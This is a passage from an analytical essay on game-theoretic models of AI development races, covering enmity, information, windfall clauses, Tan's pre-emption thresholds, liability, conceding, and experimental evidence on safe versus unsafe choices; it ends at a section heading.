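The model never mentions resources or attitudes to risk, but it doesn't need to. It has only three outcomes, so everything about a team's preferences is contained in one number:

e = (u_W − u_L) / (u_W − u_D)

Enmity is the gap in value between winning and losing, as a fraction of the gap between winning and disaster. A team could have high enmity without hating its rivals, simply because losers get almost nothing. As long as losing is better than disaster, greater concavity lowers enmity, because it raises the value of a safe loss relative to winning and disaster.

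In the earlier example, where a loser keeps a quarter of what a winner would have, enmity is 1 − 0.25^ρ. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams and μ = 0.5.

| ρ | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | Every capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 0.75 | 67% | 81% | 78% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0% | 70% | 24% |

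Now that the risk is no longer a fixed number, concavity makes each team more careful, which makes the race safer for the others too. How much safer depends heavily on information. With no information, strong concavity eliminates the risk, but if teams know only their own capabilities, it hardly helps. In that case, stronger teams use most of their advantage to take precautions, which leaves all the scores close together. A weak team that became slightly more careful would fall behind many even weaker rivals, which take even fewer precautions. Even if enmity fell almost to zero, the risk in this example would still be about 67 percent.

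As before, concavity has no effect if losing is as bad as disaster. It may also matter less in the future than now. Superintelligence 28 summarizes the point in Bostrom's book that extra resources would lose value more slowly if they could buy more time to live instead of more entertainment than anyone has time for.

Low enmity doesn't guarantee a safe race either. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, combines the public-information race with logarithmic utility. Two teams choose how much AI to use. Each unit raises consumption by about 10 percent and existential risk by about 1 percentage point. The team that uses more AI wins, after allowing for the leader's head start. In the main example, the loser gets 70 percent of the winner's consumption.

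Under logarithmic utility, the winner's extra consumption is worth about 0.36 units of utility whether the teams are rich or poor. Being alive is worth 6 units at today's consumption and 10 units after consumption grows 55-fold. Enmity therefore starts at only 0.06 and falls as everyone gets richer, which fits the argument from abundance. But if the leader's head start is small, the trailing team can overtake it by adding less than 2 percentage points of risk. To deter this, the leader increases its AI use until being alive is worth about 20 units. By then, consumption has grown about a millionfold and the chance of survival is 25 percent, compared with 67 percent at the level of AI use that is best for both teams. Each team's expected utility is 4.9, lower than the 6 it would have without AI.

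These numbers come from assumed parameters in an unfinished thesis, and the head start in particular has no clear real-world measure. The mechanism still matters. A trailing side compares the gain from winning with the extra risk of overtaking, so even a small gain can keep a race going if overtaking adds very little risk.

There is also little evidence that more risk-averse people race more carefully. Fernández Domingos and Han measured participants' attitudes to risk in a separate task and found that they didn't predict who chose Unsafe development. The rival's previous move was a much better predictor, with participants more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had. Race position had the effect that the public-information model predicts, but it was barely statistically significant, and only in some versions of the analysis. All of this evidence is indirect, because the loss in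 that experiment wasn't shared.

### When a small lead doesn't guarantee victory

In the 2013 model, the highest score wins even if the margin is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for two states. They keep the same capabilities, precautions and payoffs, but add luck. A state with score k₁ beats a state with score k₂ with probability

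1 / (1 + exp(−m × (k₁ − k₂)))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning when m is 5 and a 99 percent chance when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the original model.

Greater decisiveness (m) usually makes the race more dangerous, because each cut in precautions raises the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with m when states know no one's capability or only their own, except where there is no risk to begin with. When capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one decided almost entirely by luck. In their simulations with public information, risk rises sharply with m, then falls slightly above about m = 20.

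Luck also changes the effect of information. Two states that see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart, in which case they compete less, or that they are nearly level, in which case they cut precautions to get ahead. When small leads are decisive, the second effect can be stronger. When luck matters more, neither of two nearly level states can gain much by cutting precautions, so public information becomes safer than private information. In the main example, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, this change happens at m = 6. When leads are completely decisive, the original formulas give a risk for this example of about 49 percent with either private or public information and 20 percent with none. So the advice to keep capabilities secret, which the 2013 results seem to support, depends on how decisive a lead is, and even in a highly decisive race secrecy may make little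 difference.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. It spent heavily to speed up the work and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because the United States had also entered the war by 1942 and the project's scientists had calculated that Teller's disaster was improbable.

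The same paper considers what happens if the loser's work is dangerous too, for example because both states run risky tests before the race is over. If only the winner's precautions count, a careful state gets the full benefit of its care whenever it wins. If both states' precautions count equally, it gets only half that benefit when it wins and even less when it loses. In the example above, with no information and completely decisive leads, this change raises the risk from 20 to 56 percent. An AI race in which several developers run dangerous systems could therefore be much riskier than the original model implies.

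States may also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies might mind a disaster less than democracies do, though this is an intuition based on how the two fight wars. In their model, when one state cares less about disaster, its rival also becomes less careful in order to keep up, so one side's greater fear of catastrophe can't make a race safe on its own.

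### Sharing the winner's profits

If enmity drives the danger, competitors could agree in advance to narrow the gap between winning and losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this kind of agreement to the 2013 model. Firms promise that the winner will donate a fraction τ of the prize to good causes. Each firm rates these donations on the same scale it uses for a rival's victory. A donation enmity of 0 means the firm values donated money as much as its own, and 1 means it considers giving the money away as bad as disaster.

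With a donation enmity of g, a safe winner's prize is worth 1 − τ × g instead of 1. A loser also benefits from the donations, so the gap between winning and losing shrinks from e to (1 − τ) × e. Dividing the new gap by the new value of winning gives the enmity that now governs the race:

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ × g)

Concave utility and a windfall clause thus both narrow the gap in utility between winning and losing the race. Concavity makes a given difference in resources matter less, and the clause reduces the difference itself.

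The paper's main example has two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5. Each firm will learn every capability during the race but knows none when it decides whether to sign a clause. Without a clause, the chance of disaster is 23 percent and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58. If the winner must donate everything, nobody gains by cutting precautions, so the risk falls to zero. With a donation enmity of 0.4, each firm's expected payoff rises to 0.6, so the firms should sign. They should sign whenever donation enmity is below about 0.42.

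A pledge to donate only half the prize reduces the risk to 15 percent, but the expected payoff is slightly lower than with no pledge, because the firms give up a lot of money and still face a dangerous race.

The clause is most attractive in the most dangerous races, where firms have the most to gain from safety. If enmity in the example is 1 instead of 0.5, firms should sign a full pledge as long as their donation enmity is below about 0.71.

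Firms may also sign the donation agreement after they know who is ahead. Suppose the leader would otherwise choose precautions of 0.5, enmity is 0.5 and donation enmity is 0.4. If the winner promises to donate 62.5 percent of its prize, the second firm no longer has a reason to overtake a completely careful leader. The leader gives up a quarter of the value of winning but removes a 50 percent chance of disaster, so its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second firm's rises from 0.25 to 0.56. A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe without the agreement would have no selfish reason to sign.

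These results assume that the winner keeps its promise. In the paper, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, which prevents firms from benefiting from the safety without signing. Enforcement is harder, because a firm that has just built transformative AI may be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it. If its rivals expect this, the pledge won't make them more careful. The paper argues that firms will look for credible ways to commit because they have so much to gain, but they may not find any.

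### What the model leaves out

In the model, precautions always slow a team down. Miles Brundage questions this assumption in comments included in Superintelligence 28. Customers might reward careful companies, and if useful AI has to work closely with people for long periods, making it safer might also make it more capable. To the extent that he is right, the same investment would improve both a team's score and its precautions, and competition would be less dangerous than the model implies.

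Nobody in the model can decline to build AI. Everyone can take complete precautions, which remove all risk, but even if they all do, the race still has a winner, so no one can choose a guaranteed share instead. Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that everyone enters the race. They note that this is unrealistic, since most states have never tried to build nuclear weapons.

Roussel and colleagues' main addition to the 2013 model is a choice between two distinct policies, one of which is a pause, though the pause only slows a state down and one side still wins. They also present their model as a departure because disaster can be worse than winning is good, but the 2013 model can already handle that case. With a winner's advantage of W and a loss of C from disaster, enmity is W / (1 + C). If the winner takes everything and disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, enmity is 0.1, a value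 the 2013 model allows. Their winner-takes-all thresholds for keeping a mutual pause and for pausing alone correspond to enmities of about 0.39 and 0.10.

Enmity above 1, the "Better dead than Red" case, is also missing. The formulas suggest that with two teams, no information and μ = 1, raising enmity from 1 to 2 would increase the risk from 50 to 75 percent. They also suggest that it would make no difference with public information, because the leader can always stay ahead by keeping its precautions no higher than its lead, even if the trailing team takes none.

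Finally, each team in the model chooses its precautions only once, and then the race ends. Real competitors can watch each other, slow down when a system looks dangerous and speed up again later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that face a continuing risk of disaster whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. When the firms are level with each other, they pause if AI is only slightly ahead of safety research but race if it is far ahead, so their caution depends on how far the race has already gone.

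## Why the shared loss may not deter a competitor whose rival will race anyway

The 2013 model is about how much care competitors choose to take. Near the end of a race, they may face a cruder choice between deploying a system that might be misaligned and waiting while the rival deploys one that is just as dangerous. David Tan modeled this choice in a paper released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, and concluded that the size of the disaster has no effect on who wants to go first.

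### Three thresholds

Two states with linear utility compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader. It pays a cost I, and the race is over. With probability π the AI is aligned, so π is 1 − q in the notation used above. Aligned AI produces a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader gets the rest. If the AI is misaligned, each state loses D. The expected payoffs of the leader (L) and the follower (F) are

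L = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

F = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

A state that expects its rival to deploy should go first if L is greater than F. The disaster term, (1 − π) × D, is in both payoffs, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. What remains is a threshold for the prize, above which going first is better than following:

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

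Whether deploying is worth its risk is another matter. For that we compare L with 0, the payoff if nobody deploys, and the disaster counts in full:

V_S = (I + (1 − π) × D) / ((1 − S) × π)

A planner who cared about both states would add L and F together. How they divide the prize then makes no difference, but the disaster counts twice:

V_social = (I + 2 × (1 − π) × D) / π

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the AI has an 80 percent chance of being aligned, deploying lowers the deployer's payoff by 1, and a disaster lowers each side's payoff by 10. The thresholds are then 1.25, 3.75 and 6.25.

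Tan calls the zone between the first two the "suicide region." If the prize is 2, the leader expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = −1.4, and the follower expects −2. Both would be better off if nobody deployed. But a side that is sure its rival will deploy does 0.6 better by deploying first.

A worse disaster only widens this region. If D is 100 instead of 10, V_P is still 1.25, while V_S rises to 26.25. Tan infers that a "warning shot," meaning a limited AI disaster that frightens everyone, won't slow the race unless it also changes the rules. That is right if the scare only raises estimates of D. The probability of disaster, unlike D, doesn't cancel completely, because a winner enjoys the prize only if its AI is aligned. If π falls to 0.5 in the example, V_P rises from 1.25 to 2, a small change compared with the rise in V_S from 3.75 to 12.

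A rival may deploy at a loss because it expects to lose more by following. Suppose both sides plan to wait until the prize reaches 3.75, where the leader breaks even. The follower would get −2, so each side would rather deploy slightly earlier. Each can foresee that the other will reason the same way, so the prize at which they would deploy falls to 1.25. At that point both leader and follower expect −2, and competition has eliminated the advantage of leading.

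This chain depends on an initial belief that the prize will one day be big enough to justify deploying alone. If both sides knew the prize would never exceed 3.75, neither would want to deploy except to forestall the other. Holding back together would then also be an equilibrium, as it is in the AI Impacts game described earlier. A competitor can use the cancellation effect to decide how to respond to a rival that will race, but not to establish that the rival will race.

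### The contrast with nuclear weapons

Nuclear war would also be a shared disaster, and fear of it has helped keep the peace. Tan explains the difference by changing one payoff. Let π now be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. A state that doesn't strike survives, so it gets 0 instead of −(1 − π) × D. Striking is therefore worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π) × D) / π, which rises with D. If a first strike has only a 10 percent chance of working, the prize in the example would have to exceed 100.

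In a January 2026 article for the Lowy Institute, Tan writes that in the AI race mutually assured destruction is "merely a baseline condition." According to the article, Washington and Beijing know that the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first, and states regard defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. The model's result requires a much weaker assumption about defeat. In the example, a follower gets 0 if the leader's AI is aligned and loses 10 if it isn't, so the disaster term cancels even though losing the race to an aligned AI is far better than disaster.

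Part of the contrast comes from Tan's assumption that the nuclear rival holds its fire while the AI rival is about to deploy. A state that was sure of a nuclear attack would also have a reason to strike first. The real difference is that the threat of retaliation gives a nuclear rival a reason to wait, but a country that has just lost the race to an aligned AGI may have nothing left to strike back with.

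### Competitors who think they are safer

So far both sides' AI has been equally risky. Suppose instead that a competitor thinks its own system has a chance π_self of being aligned and its rival's has a lower chance, π_rival. In a winner-takes-all race, its gain from leading is

L − F = π_self × V − I + D × (π_self − π_rival)

The last term, which Tan calls the saviour premium, makes the disaster matter to the decision again, but as a reason to hurry. If a competitor thinks it has an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster and its rival has a 75 percent chance, it should go first once the prize exceeds 0.625, half the earlier threshold. If it puts the rival's chance at 70 percent, it should go first even if the prize is worth nothing. A warning shot that raised everyone's estimate of D would give this competitor more reason to hurry.

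Tan sees this reasoning in the explanations that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have given for building frontier AI. A developer that is safer than its rival does lower the risk by winning. But two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong. Hurrying can also eliminate the safety advantage that justified it.

### Liability and a share for the follower

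Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. One is to make the leader liable for an extra amount, P, if its AI is misaligned. The follower doesn't owe this money, so it doesn't cancel, and in a winner-takes-all race the pre-emption threshold becomes

V_P = (I + (1 − π) × P) / π

Setting the liability P to 2D, which is 20 in the example, raises the threshold to 6.25, the social threshold. A liability of 10 raises it only to 3.75. The liability has to cover the harm to both sides because the leader's own loss of 10 in a disaster does nothing to discourage it from going first. It would suffer the same loss as a follower.

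No company or state could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and after an extinction nobody would be left to collect. So Tan suggests that the leader deposit money in advance, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account, and forfeit the deposit if it deploys its AI without an independent safety certificate. Unlike the penalty in the formula, this one applies whether or not the AI turns out to be misaligned. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 4 would have the same effect in the example as a liability of 20. That makes the idea more practical for companies under a common government. Rival states would first have to accept an authority that could keep their money, and Tan concedes that a leader might treat the deposit as a fair price for dominance.

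Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the follower needs a share of 0.4. At a prize of 6.25, AI is worth 5 on average after allowing for the chance of misalignment, so the leader gets 3 and the follower gets 2. Each faces an expected loss of 2 from disaster, and the leader also pays the cost of 1, so both end up with 0. With this split, all three thresholds are 6.25, so the suicide region disappears.

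The follower's share must be larger when the disaster is worse, but it never has to exceed one half. For example, it is about 0.49 if D is 100. At one half or more, the leader gets no more of the prize than the follower and also pays for deployment, so each side would prefer the other to go first, however valuable the AI is. Tan accepts some excess delay as a margin for error.

The winner may be too powerful to hold to a promise to share the prize, a difficulty described in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Liability requires some way to check what competitors are deploying, and Tan also wants monitoring alongside prize-sharing. Seeing each other's progress calms both sides while they are far from AGI, but monitoring can backfire late in the race. A trailing side that sees its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unfinished system of its own. A guaranteed share of the prize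 would give it less reason to rush.

### The same comparison with concave utility

Tan's competitors have linear utility, and we might hope that more risk-averse ones would behave differently. With the general utilities, and leaving out the cost of deployment, leading is worth π × u_W + (1 − π) × u_D and following is worth π × u_L + (1 − π) × u_D. The difference is

π × (u_W − u_L)

The utility of disaster cancels out regardless of the utility function's shape. Concavity can make the utility gap between winning and losing small compared with the cost of deploying, which may be enough to keep a competitor from going first. But winning still has higher utility as long as the winner ends up with more than the loser, so even an extremely risk-averse competitor prefers to lead if leading costs nothing extra.

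Take the earlier competitor whose utility is x^ρ, who keeps a quarter of what a winner would have if it loses, and for whom disaster is worth 0. With an 80 percent chance of alignment whoever leads, its options are worth the following:

| ρ | Leading | Following | A half share with no race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

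The linear competitor prefers leading to a half share, so by its own standards the race is not a mistake. The competitor with ρ = 0.1 would much rather have the half share. If its rival is going to deploy anyway, it still does better by leading, but only by 0.1. Risk aversion has reduced its incentive to go first, but has also moved it into the suicide region, where it races even though it would prefer that nobody did.

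### When leading is riskier than following

In a competitor's choice between racing and holding back, the expected loss from disaster cancels out only if disaster is equally likely whoever deploys and whenever they do it. If the competitor's own decision changes that probability, the loss affects which option is better for it. The two sides don't need to have equal amounts to lose, because each compares only its own payoffs.

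A trailing side usually can't lead without cutting corners. Its AI is then less likely to be aligned than its rival's, and the formula for the saviour premium works in reverse. In a winner-takes-all race, it should go first only if the prize exceeds

(I + D × (π_rival − π_self)) / π_self

Suppose the rival's AI has an 80 percent chance of being aligned. If overtaking would lower that chance to 70 percent, the threshold rises from 1.25 to 2.86, and if it would lower it to 50 percent, the threshold rises to 8. In this case, a larger disaster makes the competitor more reluctant. With D at 100, a drop of 10 percentage points raises the threshold to 15.7. This is the same trade-off as the break-even added risk calculated earlier, with a cost of deployment included.

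Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, analyze when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safer. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the trailing side isn't very capable, the trailing side doesn't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. They contrast this with races between highly hostile competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that mistakes can also add to the danger, because a side that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety.

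In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the hazard depends on how far the most advanced AI has moved ahead of safety research. The leading firm can make everyone safer for a while by slowing to the pace of safety research until its rival catches up. If the hazard is high enough, the leader gains from doing this even if the rival never slows down. In one example, where safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development, the leader gains from slowing down only if the hazard is above 1 per unit of time. At 0.9, its payoff is 0.345 for racing and 0.340 for slowing down. A greater shared danger therefore does deter racing in this model, unlike in Tan's, because the leader's restraint reduces the danger until the rival catches up.

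Waiting may also make deployment safer. In Tan's model, the chance of alignment grows with the time spent on research, as π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time of deployment and λ is how fast safety research progresses. But the comparison between leading and following assumes that deployment happens at the same time in either case. If holding back led the rival to deploy after twice as much research time, the chance of alignment in the example would be 96 percent instead of 80. The threshold for going first now would be 3.25, close to the 3.75 at which deployment is worth its risk.

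This objection is weaker if the rival's deployment date is fixed and known. Deploying a day before the rival, rather than in half the time, captures the whole prize and adds almost no risk. The rival can then move to a day before that. Each step adds very little risk for whoever takes it, but enough of them can use up all the time for safety research. Extra time for safety research matters much to the decision only if the competitor would have to deploy far ahead of its rival, perhaps because it can't tell when the rival will be ready, or if its own restraint would lead the rival to slow down.

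### The case for conceding

A rival that races because it fears losing may stop racing once it has won. This argument came up in a LessWrong discussion, *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019*. One commenter compared an AI race to a dollar auction, a game in which bidders keep raising their bids because they must pay even if they lose. Each team would accept a bit more risk to get ahead, until both had abandoned caution.

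Another commenter replied with an extreme case. Suppose one team has raised its risk of disaster to 99 percent and the other, slightly ahead, to 98 percent. If the first team committed to not building the technology, the other could slow down and cut its risk to about 1 percent. On a scale from 0 for disaster to 1 for a safe win, conceding is worth 0.99 × u_L, where u_L is the value of losing without a disaster. Racing on is worth only 0.01, even if the first team is certain to win the race. Conceding is therefore better unless losing is almost exactly as bad as disaster.

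The choice is much less clear at lower levels of risk. If winning carries a 20 percent risk of disaster and conceding would reduce the risk to 1 percent, a competitor should concede only if it values a safe loss at more than about 0.81 of the value of a safe win. Whether it does can depend on how concave its utility is. A competitor that would keep a quarter of what a winner has values losing at 0.25 if its utility is linear, 0.5 with square-root utility and 0.87 if ρ is 0.1, so it should concede only in the last case.

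In Tan's example, conceding is worth −2 because the rival deploys the same risky system whether or not anyone is chasing it. If the rival made its AI completely safe after the competitor conceded, conceding would be worth 0. Going first would then be better only for a prize above 3.75, and the suicide region would disappear.

The commenter who had compared the race to an auction agreed that a team could back down, but pointed out that this turns the race into a game of chicken. Each side wants the other to back down first, so each has a reason to look as if it will never back down.

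A competitor's choice also depends on whether its rival would slow down too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep advancing a technology until they choose to stop for good. Only further advances create danger, so the danger ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival, no longer under threat from it, will find the remaining gains too small to justify the risk and stop as well.

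The point at which competing firms stop can still be very dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard rate for disaster starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. A firm that isn't competing for market share would stop when the hazard reached 0.3, the rate at which advancing raises its profits. Competition for market share lifts that rate to 0.8, and both firms can continue until the hazard reaches that level. The paper's formulas imply a 22 percent chance of disaster by the first stopping point and a 78 percent chance by the second.

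If a firm takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, the first to stop loses ground while the danger continues, so there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Distrust has a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that would both stop immediately if each could count on the other, but suspect that the other may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Faster detection doesn't always help at this level of trust, because it also makes firms more tempted to wait for proof that the rival has stopped before stopping themselves.

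Some AI executives have described their own position this way. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind. When an interviewer asked him in January 2026 about advocating a pause that every competitor would join, he answered "I think so." Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

People do respond to a rival's restraint, at least in the laboratory. Fernández Domingos and Han found that participants tended to follow their opponent's previous move. They also simulated how strategies would spread if players copied the successful ones. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, the most successful strategy began with Safe and then responded to the opponent's last move. At 60 percent, the most successful strategy began with Unsafe and then responded, and at 10 percent it chose Unsafe every time. Because the risk wasn't shared,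 these results show that restraint can spread from one competitor to another, but not that a shared risk would cause it to spread.

With more than two competitors, the one that concedes may leave the others racing against each other. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down, its rivals' odds of winning improve. A rival with better odds has more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives it a reason to slow down too. But when there are more than two labs, its odds also move closer to even, where a little extra speed changes them most, and this gives it a reason to speed up. If one of three labs slows down slightly, the other two slow down if the prize for winning is more than three times what each lab would have anyway, and speed up if it is less. With only two labs, the rival always slows down, but by less than the first lab did.

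## What changes when the loss falls unequally

A competitor can ignore disaster when choosing between leading and following only if disaster would leave it equally badly off in either position. That is a reasonable assumption about human extinction, but a smaller accident might ruin the side that caused it while its rival survives.

### The gain from leading

Let u_D be the value of a disaster to the leader, and let u_T be its value to the trailing side. Leading is worth (1 − q) × u_W + q × u_D, and following is worth (1 − q) × u_L + q × u_T. The gain from leading is the difference:

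(1 − q) × (u_W − u_L) − q × (u_T − u_D)

The last term is the chance of disaster times how much better the trailing side fares in it than the leading side. If both sides fare equally badly, the term is zero.

The table shows the gain from leading for the same competitor as before, which, if it loses, keeps a quarter of what a winner would have. The risk of disaster is 50 percent, utility is x^ρ, and a disaster leaves the leader with nothing.

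| ρ | Disaster ruins both sides | Trailing side keeps its quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | −0.37 |

A private loss therefore deters racing more than a shared loss of the same size. This is consistent with the earlier result that sharing the risk makes a race worth less. Sharing the risk lowers the value of trailing, which reduces the value of the race overall but makes leading more attractive compared with trailing.

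Concave utility also matters much more when the loss is private. If the leader's disaster can't harm the trailing side, following has a certain payoff, much like a guaranteed share. The highest risk of disaster a competitor should accept to lead is then (u_W − u_L) / (u_W − u_D), which is 75 percent with linear utility, 50 percent with square-root utility and 13 percent when ρ is 0.1. With a fully shared loss and no cost of deployment, a competitor with any of these three utility functions would lead at any risk short of certain disaster.

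*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) lists identical losses for both players as a limitation of the model, but the result requires only that each player's loss be the same whether it leads or follows.

In Tan's numerical example, the prize needed to justify going first would rise from 1.25 to 3.75 if the follower escaped the disaster. Deployment becomes worth its risk at 3.75, so neither side would then have a reason to deploy at a loss.

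The inequality can also be reversed. If a leader could shelter its own people from an accident that devastated its rival, u_T would be lower than u_D, and the danger would be another reason to lead.

### A race in which only the reckless lose

A family of models by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues starts from a loss that falls only on the team that ignores safety. The first, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), describes teams that need W rounds of safe development to reach supremacy in some area of AI. A team that ignores safety works s times as fast and finishes in W/s rounds. The first to finish wins a prize B, and teams that finish together split it. In each round, the teams also share a market worth b in proportion to their speed, and safe teams pay a cost c. A team that always ignores safety has a probability r of a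 setback that wipes out everything it has earned. A team that ignores safety half the time has half that risk.

In the main example, s is 1.5, B is 10,000, b is 4 and c is 1. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is so large that the income from each round hardly matters. Ignoring that income, a team's average payoff per round is as follows:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 50 | 0 |
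| Team is unsafe | 150 × (1 − r) | 75 × (1 − r) |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when r is above 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent, because 50 is then more than 75 × (1 − r).

Safe development spreads only at much higher risks. Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which simulated teams tend to copy others that earn more and occasionally try something new. A strategy has the advantage if it is more likely to take over a population using the other strategy than the reverse. In a large population, this is the strategy whose row in the table has the larger sum. Safe development has the advantage when 50 is more than 225 × (1 − r), or when r is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78 percent here.

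When the risk is below 33 percent, unsafe development spreads and leaves the teams better off. Above 78 percent, safe development spreads and leaves them better off. In between, unsafe development spreads even though every team would be better off if all were safe. With five teams instead of two, this middle range extends to 94 percent, because a single unsafe team can beat all the safe ones.

"Better" here refers only to the teams' average payoff. Han and colleagues call the lowest range an "innovation zone" and warn against regulating it, but that advice would be hard to defend if a 30 percent risk of disaster also fell on people outside the race.

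Later work on the same model examines ways to shrink the middle range. A penalty for unsafe development adds to the private loss, much as Tan's liability does. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this research, reports that penalizing every unsafe team reduces recklessness in the middle range but also suppresses useful risk-taking in the lowest range. Penalizing only teams that had voluntarily promised to be safe largely avoids that side effect. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) varies which teams compete with each other. Unsafe development becomes much less common when a few teams have many competitors and most have few, but arranging the teams in a regular grid makes almost no difference.

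### When careful teams lose too

Han and colleagues also test what happens if a safe team loses a fraction γ of its earnings when its reckless rival suffers a disaster. At γ = 0 only the reckless team loses, and at γ = 1 the safe team loses everything too.

In the short race, this makes little difference because, under the gain formula, a safe team that loses to a reckless one has earned almost nothing and so has almost nothing to lose in a disaster.

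In a very long race, income from each round matters more than the distant prize, so a trailing team also has income to lose. Here Han and colleagues find that sharing the loss makes unsafe development more common. If nobody detects unsafe work, a team that always develops safely has the advantage over a reckless one when r is above 64 percent with a private loss, or above 74 percent with a fully shared one. For a team that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move, the threshold rises from 25 to 50 percent.

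Han and colleagues see this as an improvement, because below 50 percent the teams earn more when all of them are reckless. That holds only if nobody outside the race is at risk. In their shared version, the chance of disaster is also the same whether one team is reckless or both are. If each reckless team added its own danger, two of them would do worse than these figures show.

### The same race with human players

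In their experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a short version of this race, with the same payoffs in each round. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. Everyone who finished received £2 and could earn up to £5 more. The winner's prize was £2, while choosing Unsafe earned about 3 pence more per round than choosing Safe.

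A participant's risk was the maximum risk for their group multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing all their earnings from the race.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The drop is statistically significant, but Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. About 69 percent of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group, so the groups differed in more than their risk.

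The effect of falling behind is more complicated than the paper's title suggests, because it depends on the previous round's choices. Fernández Domingos and Han estimate it with a regression rather than giving a single percentage for participants who were behind. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. But if the participant had just chosen Unsafe, each step ahead raised the odds by roughly a fifth. For comparison, in a simpler version of the analysis, the odds more than doubled after the rival had chosen Unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* also reports that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, which is unsurprising when unsafe moves are faster.

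The finding that attitudes to risk didn't predict who chose Unsafe rests on a single question, in which each participant picked one of six coin-toss gambles before the race. These ranged from a sure 56 pence to an even chance of 4 pence or £1.40. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are consistent with the boldest gamblers' odds of choosing Unsafe being anywhere from about a third lower to a fifth higher than those of the most cautious. And someone whose utility is strongly concave over a lifetime's wealth may have no reason to be cautious about a pound. The result is therefore weak evidence about how concave utility would affect a government's choices when the stakes are enormous.

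Participants could avoid the private setback by staying behind, but a shared catastrophe would remove that protection. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival always chooses Unsafe. A participant who does the same will tie and can expect only 6.8 units, where 100 units are worth £2. A participant who starts with Safe and then chooses Unsafe stays half a step behind for the whole race, never faces the setback, and can expect 16.6 units. This is why, of the four simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compare, only starting with Safe and then copying the rival is an equilibrium at 90 percent.

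If a single draw applied to both players, the winner's setback would also wipe out the loser. Staying half a step behind would then be worth only 1.7 units, while matching the rival would still be worth 6.8, so always choosing Unsafe would be an equilibrium too. This calculation assumes that players care only about their own earnings, but real participants might hold back to avoid ruining someone else. Only an experiment with a shared loss could show whether that concern outweighs the added incentive to race.

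### Accidents that might be contained

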